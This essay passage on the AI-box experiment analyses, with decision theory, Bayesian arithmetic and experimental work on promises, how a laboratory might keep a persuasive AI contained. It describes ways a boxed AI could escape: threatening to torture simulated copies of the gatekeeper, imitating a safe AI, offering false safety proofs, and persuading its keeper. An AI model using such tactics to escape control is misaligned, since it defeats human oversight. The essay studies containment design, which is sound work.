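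This is close to Gauthier's early position, and it is open to the objection that made him abandon it. The objection is that someone whose policy has led him into the unlucky case keeps following it towards a loss he can foresee. A defender of the policy can reply that it kept this person out of such cases most of the time, and could do so only because he would accept the loss. That is a good reason to want to be such a person. Kavka and the early Gauthier disagreed about whether it is also a reason to perform the act.

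The theories become more persuasive when the AI is the one making threats. Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post *The AI in a box boxes you* (2010) describes such a threat. The AI tells the gatekeeper that unless he releases it, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. Each copy will first relive his last five minutes exactly, and will be tortured only if it refuses to release the AI. The AI then asks how certain he is that he is outside the box.

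If he believes all this, he should think he is almost certainly a copy, because there are millions of copies and only one original. A copy cannot release a real AI, so he protects nobody by refusing and escapes torture by agreeing. Agreeing therefore looks prudent as a single act, but the original gatekeeper reasons the same way, and when he agrees he lets out a real AI.

Someone who chooses a policy considers the original and the copies together, since they will all decide alike. If they give in, the AI goes free, and any AI that can foresee this has a reason to make the threat. If they refuse, the AI has used a great deal of computing power on the copies and gained nothing, so an AI that predicts refusal has no reason to begin. Gauthier also suggested that the rational response to a would-be threatener may be to resist threats as a policy, and that threats might be altogether irrational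 in a world of fully rational people.

The gatekeeper could also punish the threat by deleting the AI. This would end any copies as well, though perhaps not soon enough if they experience time much faster than he can type. Ignoring the threat lets him keep the machine, but it leaves the AI free to try something else. He also has a reason to delete the AI apart from punishment, because a threat of mass torture is evidence of what it would do outside. A participant in the *AI box* thread called AIs of this sort "a clear dead end".

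But the AI may have committed itself first. Suppose it has already resolved to torture the copies of any gatekeeper who refuses, whether or not this gets it released. The gatekeeper's policy of refusing then can't deter it, and he seems to do better by yielding. An AI that chooses its own policy may adopt this one because it gives gatekeepers a reason to yield. Each side wants the other to treat its policy as fixed, and it isn't obvious that the earlier commitment should prevail. Even if the gatekeeper made his promise before anyone switched the AI on, the AI can still base its policy on a prediction of how people like him behave.

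The gatekeeper's ignorance gives him some protection. Schelling's house buyer had to show the seller his contract, but a boxed AI can show the gatekeeper only text. He can't check whether it has committed itself to anything or is running any copies, so he can adopt a policy of ignoring such claims. If the AI has committed itself, the policy will have terrible consequences. But the alternative is to release an AI willing to torture millions of people to get what it wants, and he could hardly expect it to behave better once it was free.

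### The vow as a fence

One can also argue, as Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), another LessWrong post, does, that a gatekeeper should respect a public vow for its own sake, without asking what it achieves on each occasion. Alexander imagines someone offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to commit murder. The pill seems harmless and he could do a lot of good with the money, but each pill makes him mind the next a little less, until he is somebody the original Gandhi would have been horrified to become. Gandhi can take a few pills safely only if he commits beforehand to a line he will not cross, say at 95% of his original reluctance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) uses the term "dynamic choice problem" for cases like this, in which each choice seems to serve a person's concerns but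 the series does not.

A gatekeeper who starts to read the AI's messages has a similar problem. Suppose he values each message at 3.5 and the loss from release is 1,000. The first message raises the chance that he releases the AI by 0.1 percentage points, the second by another 0.2, the third by another 0.3, and so on. The first three messages therefore add expected losses of 1, 2 and 3. The fourth would add 4, which is more than it is worth to him, so he plans to stop after three.

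But suppose each message also lowers his estimate of the loss by a fifth. At the fourth message, he puts the loss at 512, so reading it seems to add only about 2 to his expected loss. He reads it, and on these figures no later message seems to add as much as the 3.5 he gains from it. After ten messages he has gained 35 but, by his original estimate, added 55 to his expected loss. By that estimate he should have stopped after three, but his lowered estimates give him no reason to stop there.

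Vowing to destroy the AI at once gives the gatekeeper a more obvious point at which to stop. He has told his friends about the vow, and he will know when he breaks it. The *AI box* thread shows how easily people break it anyway. When someone proposed an AI that simply offered useful advice, one participant was sure he wouldn't release it but admitted that he hadn't destroyed it either.

It can be reasonable to keep a vow only because one made it. *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009), a blog post, explains this with what the psychologist George Ainslie called private side bets. A person stakes his trust in his own resolutions on keeping this one. If he breaks it, he has less reason to expect that he will keep the next, so resolving gives him a reason to act that he didn't have before. The toxin contract forbids bets with other people, but it can't easily forbid a private one.

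But a private side bet still only adds a penalty for breaking the promise, and a large enough offer can outweigh that penalty just as it can outweigh a loss of money. The vow to destroy the AI is therefore most likely to hold at the AI's first sentence, when the AI has had the least chance to change what the gatekeeper thinks it is worth. With the promise to refuse, the clear line is release itself, so the gatekeeper may gradually become less afraid of the AI and reach that line only when he is about to open the box.

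## If the promise must be kept, why put a person at the gate?

If a gatekeeper has vowed to type "AI DESTROYED" whatever appears on the screen, a few lines of code could do the job better, because curiosity or pity might lead a person to break the vow. One participant in the *AI box* thread pointed out that the AI's makers could have taken a single message and then deleted the AI automatically, and argued that putting a human in charge instead "implies that we want there to be a possibility of failure."

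Failure here means the AI survives. The objection also applies to the promise to refuse. A laboratory that never wants to release its AI can build a box with no release command, so that nobody has to refuse anything. If it installs the command and authorizes someone to use it, the laboratory presumably expects that he might one day have a good reason to.

Even if the promise must be kept, there may be other reasons to put a person at the gate. The AI-box game tests human resolve, so a script couldn't take the person's place. A threat to destroy the AI only if it argues for release also requires someone to judge whether it has done so. The gatekeeper's job could be limited to that judgment, just as a football referee decides whether the ball crossed the line but can't award a goal because he thinks a team deserved one. But the vow in the 2013 variant leaves nothing to judge, so outside a game,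 a person there would be useful only for breaking it.

If a script will always delete the AI, the makers would save money by not building the AI. They might still get something out of it if the script saved one message for people to read afterwards. One participant in the thread thought even that was fairly risky, because people would be considering advice from a superintelligence that might be hostile.

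The makers probably want a gatekeeper who breaks his promise when he has a good reason to, and only then. Whether they can have one depends on how well he can tell good reasons from bad ones.

### Rules and discretion

Economists have long debated a similar choice between rules and discretion. An official with discretion does whatever looks best at the time, while a rule settles in advance what he will do. Discretion seems bound to be better, because he can still do what the rule would require whenever that is best.

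*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that officials can get a worse result by choosing the best act at each moment, even if they agree on the right goal and know exactly what their policies will do. This is because a planner is playing against rational people, who form expectations about what the planner will do, rather than against nature.

The St. Louis Fed article *Rules vs. Discretion* illustrates the point with flood relief. After a flood wrecks people's homes, the kind and sensible thing is to help them rebuild. But if people expect this help, more of them will build where it floods. A government that could bind itself to refuse, for example by a constitutional amendment against flood relief, would have fewer wrecked homes.

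The Nobel Prize committee (2004) describes this as a time consistency problem. A government chooses the plan that is best for its citizens, then has reason to depart from it when it can choose again. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that this was surprising because Kydland and Prescott found the problem even in a society of identical households, whereas complaints about a greedy despot are easy to understand.

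A loyal, strong-willed gatekeeper can therefore still do badly if he is given discretion. He may want exactly what the laboratory wants and respond sensibly to everything he reads, but if the AI knows that he will release it for a good enough reason, it has an incentive to supply one. A doctor can safely change a treatment as the symptoms change because a disease doesn't produce symptoms in order to get a particular drug.

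A separate argument for rules doesn't depend on anyone's expectations. According to the St. Louis Fed article, Milton Friedman argued that officials have imperfect information and tools, so they may make things worse even when they mean well. He proposed letting the money supply grow by a fixed percentage, which would at least do no harm. A gatekeeper who knows little about the machine he is talking to might prefer a simple rule for the same reason.

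But nobody can write a rule for every situation. The economists Halac and Yared, writing about limits on government borrowing, note that a fiscal constitution can't prescribe a policy for every shock, so some discretion may be best. A rule for an AI box would have the same gaps. For example, a rule triggered by any mention of release would apply even if someone had only asked the AI to summarise an article about AI boxes.

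### Freedom up to a limit

One can also give a person only some freedom. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) works out how much to give someone who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend.

He divides a sum of money between spending now, *c*, and saving for later, *k*. Beforehand he wants to maximise θ*U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*), where *U* and *W* measure his satisfaction from each and θ measures how pressing his present needs turn out to be. When the time comes he learns θ, but temptation makes him maximise θ*U*(*c*) + β*W*(*k*) instead. The number β is at most 1, and a lower β means a stronger temptation.

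He can't fix the right amount of spending in advance because he doesn't yet know θ, and he shouldn't leave himself completely free because he will be tempted to spend too much. Nobody else can observe θ, so he can't sign a contract that lets him spend more only when he needs to. He can only remove some of his later options.

For many distributions of θ, the best arrangement is to require him to save a minimum amount and let him choose freely above it. Amador and colleagues state the exact condition, which holds, for example, whenever higher values of θ are at least as likely as lower ones.

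Suppose a person has 100 to divide between spending and saving. His need to spend, θ, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and his satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what he spends or saves. Without temptation, he would spend 33 when his needs are lowest and 60 when they are highest. With a β of 0.8 and complete freedom, he would spend 38 and 65. The best rule makes him save at least 44, so he can spend up to 56. This limit binds in the half of cases where his needs are above average.

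The rule is a compromise. He still overspends when his needs are lowest, and when they are highest he can spend only 56 although he ought to spend 60. The stronger the temptation, the less freedom he should have. At a β of 0.5, the minimum he must save rises to 50 and he saves exactly that whatever his needs, so he might as well have no choice.

The limit is set at the top because a tempted person with needs of θ behaves like an untempted one with needs of θ/β. If his θ is 1.1, he spends as an untempted person would with needs of about 1.4, which is possible. If his θ is 1.3, he spends as if his needs were above 1.6, and needs never get that high. No circumstance could justify spending that much, so he loses nothing worth having if the rule stops him.

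The same model applies to citizens who want some public spending but elect a government that wants more, and there the minimum becomes a cap on spending. A laboratory could similarly let its gatekeeper decide what to ask, how long to talk, when to end the session and whether to delete the AI, but give him no means of releasing it. This goes further than a Schelling fence, which still relies on him to stop when he reaches it.

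### When the AI supplies the information

The saver learns about his needs from events in his own life, such as a leaking roof, that nobody arranges to influence his spending. The gatekeeper learns about the AI mostly from the AI itself, which may have a stake in the gatekeeper's decision, so several of the model's assumptions fail.

In the model, chance sets θ, and the saver knows beforehand how likely each value is. In the gatekeeper's case, the AI chooses what he reads and can take his rule into account. The saver also observes θ itself, whereas the gatekeeper has to infer from text alone whether the AI is safe. The saver's earlier and later selves agree about his needs and disagree only about how much the future matters, but a gatekeeper who has come to think the AI is safe disagrees with his earlier self about a fact.

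In the model, temptation is also separate from information. Amador and colleagues let the strength of temptation vary at random in an extension, but no opponent controls it. The AI, however, can give the gatekeeper a reason to release it and make him want to do so in the same message.

The limit in the model depends on θ having a maximum, because only then is there an amount of spending that no need would justify. In one of the paper's examples, θ has no maximum and very high values are fairly common, so the best policy is to impose no limit. An AI can also promise cures and riches without any maximum. A gatekeeper who believes such promises will conclude that he needs complete freedom to accept them, which is a good reason to set his limits before he hears any.

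Finally, the saver needs discretion only because nobody else can check his needs. If outsiders could verify θ, he could write it into a contract and avoid temptation altogether. Similarly, if other people can check the evidence about the AI's safety, the laboratory can let them decide, and the gatekeeper needs no power of his own. He needs it only for evidence that he alone can judge. In practice, that evidence is the impression the AI has made on him, which the laboratory has most reason to distrust.

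### How much a message can prove

Suppose the gatekeeper thinks there is an 80% chance that the AI is safe. Compared with keeping it in the box, releasing a safe AI gains 100 and releasing an unsafe one loses 10,000. If *p* is the probability that the AI is safe, the expected value of release is 100*p* − 10,000(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than 10,000/10,100, or slightly more than 99%. At 80%, the expected value is −1,920.

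The AI now sends a message that safe AIs send 70% of the time and unsafe ones 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the gatekeeper should multiply his odds that the AI is safe by 7, the ratio of these two rates. This raises them from 4:1 to 28:1, or a probability of about 96.6%. He is right to be much more confident than before, but release is still worth about −248.

The gatekeeper starts out 80% confident that the AI is safe, which is odds of 4 to 1. To justify release, he needs odds of more than 100 to 1, so a safe AI must be over 25 times likelier than an unsafe one to send the message. If 70% of safe AIs would send it, fewer than 2.8% of unsafe ones can be likely to do so. A message that safe and unsafe AIs send equally often should leave his confidence at 80%, however moving it is.

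The gatekeeper could get there by combining weaker evidence if the messages were independent, meaning that an unsafe AI that manages to send the first is no more likely than other unsafe AIs to send the second. Two such messages with a likelihood ratio of 7 each would multiply his odds by 49, to 196 to 1, or 99.5%. But the messages are probably not independent, because an AI clever enough to imitate a safe one once can probably do it again.

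Unsafe AIs that can imitate a safe one perfectly limit what any conversation can prove. Let *m* be the fraction of unsafe AIs that can do this, sending any given message as often as a safe AI would. A safe AI is then at most 1/*m* times as likely as an unsafe one to send any particular message or series of messages. If *m* is one half, this ratio never exceeds 2, and a gatekeeper who starts out 80% confident that the AI is safe can't justifiably get above 88.9% by talking to it.

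The ratio can exceed 25 only if *m* is less than 4%. A gatekeeper who starts at 80% can therefore justify release on the basis of conversation only if he believes that fewer than one in 25 unsafe AIs is a perfect imitator. If he starts at 50%, he has to believe that fewer than one in 100 is. This seems hard to believe of very capable AIs, whose release would matter most.

Participants in the *AI box* thread reached the same view without doing the arithmetic. One proposed a guessing game in which a player secretly flips a coin to decide whether he is a friendly AI or one that cares only about making paperclips. He writes a message, and the readers release or destroy him. Another called the challenge pretty much impossible, because an unfriendly AI will write whatever it thinks people expect from a friendly one. A friendly AI would also want to get out, so it would probably write the same things.

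One participant saw a slight possibility of an exception, in which the AI tells people something that would seriously damage its own prospects if it were unfriendly. An unsafe AI would then have a reason not to copy a safe one, so the ratio could be high. But people would have to know independently that the information would have this effect, and he wasn't sure any such information exists.

A proof of safety looks more promising, since its validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, but the gatekeeper still has to check it. One person in the thread was 99% sure that an AI could write a false proof that he would accept as true. If he was right, a proof is another message that both safe and unsafe AIs can send. Specialists working without the AI might be better at checking the proof, but then they should make the decision instead of the gatekeeper, for the reason already given.

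The gatekeeper also has to estimate the ratio himself. If a message has a true ratio of 7 but he estimates it at 30, he will release the AI and believe that he has followed Bayes' rule. He is most likely to make this error with messages written to cause it.

### The cost of deleting a safe AI

None of this shows that the gatekeeper should delete the AI. If 80% of AIs are safe, a script that deletes every AI destroys four safe ones for each unsafe one. The inventor of the guessing game wanted to know whether anyone could get useful information out of an AI without giving in to it or destroying a friendly one. A laboratory should care about both errors.

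Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that an AI in the box is worth 10 to the laboratory and a deleted one is worth nothing. If the gatekeeper can keep or delete the AI but cannot release it, the laboratory gets 10 from each AI he keeps, whereas it gets 0 with the script. This assumes that the box works and that the AI can do no harm through its advice.

Now suppose he can also release AIs. If he releases a fraction *s* of safe AIs and a fraction *u* of unsafe ones, the average AI is worth 10 + 80*s* − 2,000*u*. If he releases every AI that sends the message described above and keeps the rest, he releases 70% of safe AIs and 10% of unsafe ones, for an average of 10 + 56 − 200 = −134. He would do far better to let the script delete them all, even though he is using real evidence and is right about most of the AIs he releases.

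If he could cut the share of unsafe AIs he releases to 1%, he would average 46, and his discretion would be well worth having. But if the AIs imitate each other so well that he releases both kinds equally often, the average is 10 − 1,920*s*, and the script does better than he does if he releases more than about one AI in 190. A gatekeeper who can't release anything still does better than both.

Deleting the AI may lose more than 10, because a deleted AI can't later be found safe and released. Suppose that other people's tests have a 40% chance of eventually clearing a safe AI for release. Since releasing it would gain 100, that chance adds 40 to the value of keeping a safe AI in the box, for a total of 50. If the AI has a mind, deleting it may also wrong it, which these figures leave out. These are reasons to keep the AI rather than delete it, but they don't justify releasing it today. Of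 the three choices, only refusing lets the gatekeeper change his mind later if better evidence arrives.

A laboratory can store a copy of the AI before deleting it, so that it loses only some time, and not the whole system, if the deletion was a mistake. The copy also makes the deletion less final, because anyone with access to the copy can restart the AI and the conversation.

Some discretion over deletion may still seem worthwhile when the rule is crude. Say a script deletes any AI that mentions release, and one safe AI in ten does so innocently. If safe AIs are worth 50 each and make up 80% of the total, the average loss from these mistakes is 0.8 × 0.1 × 50, or 4 per AI. The laboratory could let the gatekeeper overrule the script. But if he can also release the AI, unsafe ones may use the reprieve to keep talking to him. The average loss from this exceeds 4 if more than one unsafe AI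 in 500 persuades him to release it. A gatekeeper who can't release the AI can overrule the script without this danger.

A gatekeeper's discretion is therefore most useful for reversible decisions, such as what to ask, when to stop and whether to spare an AI that has triggered a crude rule. The power to release the AI is worth having only if the evidence is much more likely to come from a safe AI than from an unsafe one. If outsiders can check that evidence, they can hold the power instead. Automatic deletion makes more sense when the laboratory can't take the power of release away from the gatekeeper. It also requires a trigger that safe AIs rarely set off and a system that is cheap to rebuild. Where a safe AI would be valuable and hard to replace, the laboratory should automate refusal and leave deletion to someone's judgement.

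## Why are promises made to friends weak, and what binds better?

The gatekeeper in the 2013 variant can still spare the AI, and he is held to his word only by having told his friends what he will do. Friends may do little to enforce a promise made to them. A friend may also be the one who pleads for the AI's release, and then the gatekeeper has to refuse someone he cares about.

### Friends as the audience

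The person who receives a promise can usually cancel it. If you promise to help a friend move house and he decides to hire a firm instead, he can let you off, and you do nothing wrong by staying home. Economists call it renegotiation when the parties to an agreement change or drop it because they now prefer something else. The gatekeeper's friends like him and gain nothing if he keeps his promise, so they would probably let him off if he asked. He may even break it without asking, because he can guess that they will forgive him.

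A promise binds better if the person who can enforce it gains by doing so. Suppose the confident gatekeeper from the earlier examples, to whom further talk with the AI is worth 5, has agreed to forfeit 20 if he doesn't delete it. If the money would go to charity and a friend decides whether he has to pay, the friend loses nothing by letting him off. If the money would go to the person who decides, she will want at least 20 to let him off. He gains only 5 by keeping the AI, so he deletes it.

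Friends also seldom check whether a promise was kept, since they aren't in the room and usually learn only the outcome. A gatekeeper could read the AI's messages for ten minutes before deleting it, then tell his friends he deleted it at once. A participant in the *AI box* thread suspected that gatekeepers who expect privacy answer differently from those who know the public will read the transcript.

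If a gatekeeper's friends find out that he broke his promise, they will probably just tease him. They may even be pleased, because people who enjoy these games often want to know what the AI would say. SoundLogic, a gatekeeper who lost to Tuxedage, was curious beforehand about what it would feel like to face the arguments. Friends with the same curiosity will ask what the AI wrote, and a gatekeeper who deleted the AI after one line will have little to tell them.

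### What a bare promise does

Promises affect what people do even without a forfeit. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had anonymous pairs play for money at a Californian university. Player A could end the game with $5 each or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that paid A $12 unless it came up 1. If A got nothing, A never learned whether B had rolled.

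When B couldn't write to A, 44% of the Bs chose to roll. When B could send a note first, 67% rolled. Notes from A to B made no significant difference. In another version, where A could secure $7 for each of them instead of $5, notes from B raised the share who rolled from 25% to 49%.

Across both versions, 79% of the Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who could have promised but didn't. This gap probably exaggerates the effect of promising, because people who already intend to roll are more likely to promise to. The rise from 44% to 67% is a better guide, since the experimenters decided who could write.

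Charness and Dufwenberg explained the result by guilt. Let τ be B's estimate of how likely A thought he was to roll. B then believes A expected to get $10τ on average, and if he doesn't roll, he feels guilty in proportion to that amount. He rolls if γ × 10τ is greater than the $4 he gives up by rolling, where γ measures how sensitive he is to guilt. If he thinks A was 80% sure he would roll, he rolls if γ is above 0.5. If a gatekeeper has promised his friends to destroy an AI in a game, they lose nothing if he doesn't, so the 10 in this formula becomes 0. On this theory, he would feel no guilt about breaking the promise, even if they were certain he would keep it.

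Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested whether people keep promises because others expect them to. In a similar game with 192 students in Jena, two players exchanged short messages, and most of them promised to roll. A random draw then gave one of them the choice, and in half the pairs Vanberg replaced the other player with someone from a different pair. The chooser knew about the switch and could read what somebody else had promised the new partner. The new partner didn't know about it, and so had as much reason to expect a roll as a partner who hadn't been switched.

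Choosers who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time for the partner they had promised, but only 54% of the time for a new partner who had heard the same promise from someone else. Choosers who hadn't promised and kept their partners rolled 52% of the time. Yet choosers' beliefs about what their partners expected did not differ significantly between the promised partners and the new ones. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word and feel they owe this to the person they promised.

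This is partly good news for the gatekeeper, because his word may count for something even if his friends expect little. He may also keep it when nobody is watching. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind repeat of the 2006 experiment, designed to rule out concern about what an outside observer would think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original results.

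More than a quarter of Vanberg's choosers broke a promise for €4, minutes after making it. The experiment also suggests that if a laboratory's day shift has promised the director never to release the AI, the night shift may feel no more bound than if nobody had promised, so each gatekeeper has to make the promise personally.

### Can announcing a resolution weaken it?

In *When Intentions Go Public* (2009), Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues found that people acted less on some intentions once others had noticed them. They asked 49 psychology students to write down two study plans for the coming week. The experimenter read half of the students' plans and told the other half that the page had been included in the questionnaire by mistake and would be thrown away. A week later, students whose plans had gone unread reported acting on them an average of 2.7 days, compared with 1.9 days for those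 whose plans had been read.

In a second study, law students said they intended to make the most of their opportunities to learn. They then worked on practice cases for 42 minutes if the experimenter had noticed this intention and 46 if nobody had. A third study, with 63 psychology students, found the effect only among those who strongly wanted to become clinical psychologists. Those students watched a recorded therapy session for 28 minutes if their intention had been noticed and 39 if it hadn't.

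Gollwitzer and colleagues think that when other people notice a person's intention, he already feels a little like the person he wants to become. They tested this in a fourth study, in which 24 law students marked how much they felt like a jurist at that moment. By the same reasoning, a gatekeeper who has announced that he will destroy the AI without hesitation may already feel resolute and have less need to prove it.

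The studies are small, and the 11-minute difference in the third comes from only 13 people. They also looked at long efforts to become something, such as a lawyer, whereas the gatekeeper only has to type two words. In *Does disclosing intention make it less likely that we act on it?*, the oceanographer and teacher Glessmer (2025) looked for later research that settled the question and found plenty of related work but no clear answer.

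Howard Klein and three colleagues reached a different conclusion in *When goals are known* (2019). According to Ohio State University's *Share your goals* (2019), they had 171 students set targets for a dull task, moving a slider on a screen to the number 50 as often as possible. The same assistant checked on the targets, either wearing a suit and posing as a doctoral student and expert on the topic, or wearing casual clothes and posing as a part-time worker from a community college. Students who showed their targets to the man in the suit did better than the rest, while those who showed them to the man in casual clothes did no better than students who told nobody. In another study, 292 students set a target grade for the semester. Those who told someone of higher status were more likely to reach it than those who told someone of lower status.

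Klein's explanation is that people work harder when they care what the listener will think of them. A gatekeeper would therefore do better to make his promise to a senior colleague he admires than to friends who will like him anyway. It is hard to say how far this applies to gatekeepers, because nobody was trying to talk the students out of moving the slider.

### Peers who do bind

Ordinary acquaintances can also hold people to a resolution. Breza and Chandrasekhar (2019), in *Social Networks, Reputation, and Commitment*, ran a field experiment with savers in Indian villages. Savers set themselves a target, and another villager, the monitor, received regular news of their progress. Randomly assigned monitors increased savings by 36% on average. The effect was larger when the monitor was closer to the saver in the village's social network or more central in it.

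Sixty-three percent of the monitors told other people how the saver was doing. Fifteen months after the experiment ended, other villagers had changed their minds about how responsible the savers were. One participant quoted in Breza and Chandrasekhar's supplement thought an important monitor would work better because the saver might later hope for favours from that person.

In another 30 villages, the savers chose their own monitors. Breza and Chandrasekhar found that they tended to pick people who were both close to them and well connected. So at least some people will choose an effective monitor when they want to keep a resolution.

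Monitors were more effective when they were close to the saver, so friendship alone can't explain why a gatekeeper's promise to his friends is weak. The monitors got regular reports from someone other than the saver, and they could affect how the village treated him. The gatekeeper's friends hear only his own account, and their good opinion of him probably doesn't depend on whether he deleted the AI.

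Felipe Kast, Stephan Meier and Dina Pomeranz ran two experiments on savings groups with 2,687 small entrepreneurs in Chile. Group members announced their savings targets and followed one another's progress. They made about three and a half times as many deposits as people without a group, and their average balance almost doubled. A much higher interest rate had no effect on most participants. In the second experiment, text messages about savers' progress, without any meetings, worked about as well as the groups, which suggests that regular checking matters more than meeting peers in person.

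A laboratory can easily copy this by sending every session's record to someone whose opinion the gatekeeper values. But a gatekeeper may not be able to make up for a lapse the way a saver can make up a missed deposit the next week. A colleague reading the record may still have time to step in if the gatekeeper promised to destroy the AI and is hesitating. If he promised to refuse and gave way, the AI is already free by the time the colleague finds out.

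### Money, and who should hold it

A deposit doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account with a urine test after six months. Smokers who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Only 11% accepted. Smokers who were offered the account, whether or not they accepted, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who weren't offered it, and the effect lasted in surprise tests at 12 months. If the offer helped only those who accepted, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 points.

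A deposit can work for people who make one, but most people won't make one. A laboratory could require it of every gatekeeper, though it would then lose candidates who can't spare the money. Like any forfeit, a deposit also fails if the gatekeeper receives a large enough offer.

Confident gatekeepers sometimes offer to stake large sums. One commenter on *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* offered ten-to-one odds that he would never let an AI player out, staking at least $10,000 of his own money against $1,000, with an agreed member of the forum as referee. A second commenter was willing to offer similar odds. Offering ten to one shows only that a gatekeeper thinks his chance of giving in is below one in eleven, or about 9%, since he would expect to profit at any chance below that. On the earlier figures, he ought to delete the AI if the chance is above 1%. To show that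 he was below this level, he would have to offer 99 to one.

In such a bet, the opponent collects the money if the gatekeeper gives in. A stranger won't let him off out of kindness, as a friend might. But anyone who profits when the gatekeeper breaks his word has a reason to hope he will, and the AI player is in a position to make that happen.

A rival laboratory might hold the gatekeeper to his promise better than a friend would, because it would benefit from the destruction of a competitor's AI. It would also be hard to bribe with anything less valuable than the AI. But it would benefit from the deletion even when the promise didn't require it, so it might claim that a harmless remark was an attempt at persuasion. To judge such claims, it would have to read its competitor's secrets. An independent arbitrator could settle disputes, but would gain nothing from enforcing the promise and might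 be as forgiving as a friend.

### A second person and a key

Someone with a veto can stop a release instead of punishing it afterwards. Suppose two people must both approve any release of the AI, and each has a 5% chance of giving in. If those chances are independent, the chance that both give in is 0.25%, which is below the 1% threshold.

But a message that has persuaded one colleague will probably persuade the other. If the first has given in, the chance that the second does too must be less than 20% to keep the chance of both giving in below 1%. Two friends who share an office and the same curiosity may not stay under that limit. The second person can lower the risk by staying out of the conversation with the AI and not letting the first explain why this case is special.

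Either person can use the veto to block a release that would be right. The veto also fails if the second person signs whatever the first gives him, as busy people often do. For deletion, the laboratory may want the opposite rule, so that either person can destroy the AI alone. That makes one person's hesitation less dangerous but leads to more mistaken deletions.

With a veto, the gatekeeper still holds half of the power to release. He can give up that half by handing the key to someone out of the AI's reach, preferably in another building. Then he can't release the AI on an impulse, and if he wants to for only an hour, the delay alone may prevent the release. The laboratory will also be slower to open the box when it has a good reason to.

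This arrangement fails if the gatekeeper can get the key back by asking. He may ask sincerely and persuasively, using arguments the AI has given him, and the keyholder may feel that it isn't his place to refuse. A keyholder who considers those arguments becomes a second gatekeeper, whom the AI can try to persuade through the first.

### Which self should the keyholder obey?

Psychiatrists meet the same problem in self-binding directives, sometimes called Ulysses contracts. Someone with recurring episodes of mania, for example, may write while she is well that doctors should treat her during the next episode even if she refuses. When that episode comes, the doctors have her written instruction, but she says she has changed her mind.

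The usual case for following the directive is that she wrote it with a clear head, knowing how earlier episodes began, what she said during them and what she regretted. The case against is that the person refusing treatment is the one who will undergo it. She may also have learned something since she wrote the directive, such as how bad a drug's side effects are, and being ill doesn't by itself make her wrong about that.

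Doctors can partly solve this by checking whether she is able to make the decision, using signs other than her refusal. She may have stopped sleeping or started giving away her savings, and the directive can list such signs in advance. The keyholder has a harder job, because the gatekeeper may sleep well, talk sensibly and show no sign of disturbance except that he wants to release the AI. Good evidence that the AI was safe would also make him want to release it, so the keyholder can't treat the wish itself as a symptom. If this is his first AI, the gatekeeper also has no past episodes to learn from.

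The gatekeeper's case is easier than the patient's in one respect, though. The patient's directive mainly protects her own life, so both her earlier and later wishes have a claim to respect. The gatekeeper's promise protects everyone the AI might harm, and he has no right to waive their protection, even if his later self is wiser than his earlier one. Similarly, a bank clerk can't authorise a robbery by changing his mind about the bank's rules.

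The keyholder therefore doesn't have to decide which version of the gatekeeper is the real one. He can follow written instructions from the people responsible for the project, which specify whose request counts, what evidence from outside the conversation would justify it and how long he must wait. This doesn't solve the problem of the AI persuading the people who wrote the instructions.

Besides omitting the release command, the laboratory can build the AI's computer without any connection to the outside and destroy the equipment for adding one, so that there is nobody left to persuade. This is the strongest device, but it also has the biggest drawback, because the laboratory can't release the AI even after proving it safe.

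Builders who try to make release impossible can block only the routes they have thought of. A gatekeeper who can't press a release button may still be able to carry out a disk or plug in a cable. One commenter on the 2024 game recommended planning on the assumption that careless people will let AIs out all the time. He compared this to fire safety, where electrical junctions sit inside boxes, large buildings are divided into concrete compartments, and gaps separate one building from the next. For an AI, the outer layers would include regular checks that other computers were running only the software their owners had ordered. These layers wouldn't stop a gatekeeper from breaking his promise, but they would limit the consequences.

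### When a friend asks to be let out

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes that 2024 game, in which the gatekeeper's housemate, Ra, played the AI. When Ra proposed the game, the gatekeeper dismissed the idea because she thought she couldn't lose. After a few minutes she realised that Ra seriously expected to win, and she agreed to play.

She told a few friends about the game and arranged with Ra to post about it afterwards. She and Ra staked no money, because the usual $20 meant nothing to her as a well-paid software engineer and Ra couldn't easily have afforded a sum that mattered to her. They went to separate rooms and talked only by text. After about four hours, she typed the words that released the AI, then laid her head on her desk until Ra knocked on the door.

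Her friends could do little to hold her to anything. They knew about the game, but she doesn't mention promising them she would refuse, and they weren't watching. The plan to post about the game gave her a larger audience, but those readers would learn only the result. If she owed anyone a serious effort to resist, it was presumably her opponent, Ra, who would gladly have released her from that obligation.

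By her own summary of the rules, she only had to last two hours, but she kept talking after that. A timer that closed the chat at that point would have won her the game, with no drawback. A stranger might have kept her there just as long, but it is probably harder to walk out on someone you will see the next morning.

Friendship can also protect the gatekeeper. Another player reported in the comments that he had easily kept a friend in the box around 2015. He credited this partly to unspoken norms between them, and said he wouldn't publicly offer to play strangers, who might spend weeks preparing to be as cruel to him as possible. Tuxedage advised against playing friends, but a friend may also hold back. Two games are too few to show whether friendship helps gatekeepers more than it harms them, especially as gatekeepers who win may not bother to report it.

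Some commenters doubted that the 2024 result meant much. One suspected that gatekeepers lose because they don't really care about keeping the AI in, or want other people to take AI safety more seriously. Another pointed out that secrecy makes it impossible to rule out a bribe, and proposed that a trusted third party read the log and answer a few questions about it. The gatekeeper replied that she had played to win and hadn't needed persuading about AI safety, since she already thought a real superintelligence would get out. She defended the secrecy because she had said things she wouldn't want posted and thought the conversation would have gone differently without privacy.

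She observed that Ra knows her well, but that an AI could too if it had read everything she had confided to friends online. A gatekeeper who talks to the same AI every day for months might come to see it as a friend, and would then have to refuse it each time he came to work. The laboratory could move him to another job before this happened, but his replacement would have to make a new promise.

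## Do people keep such resolutions under pressure?

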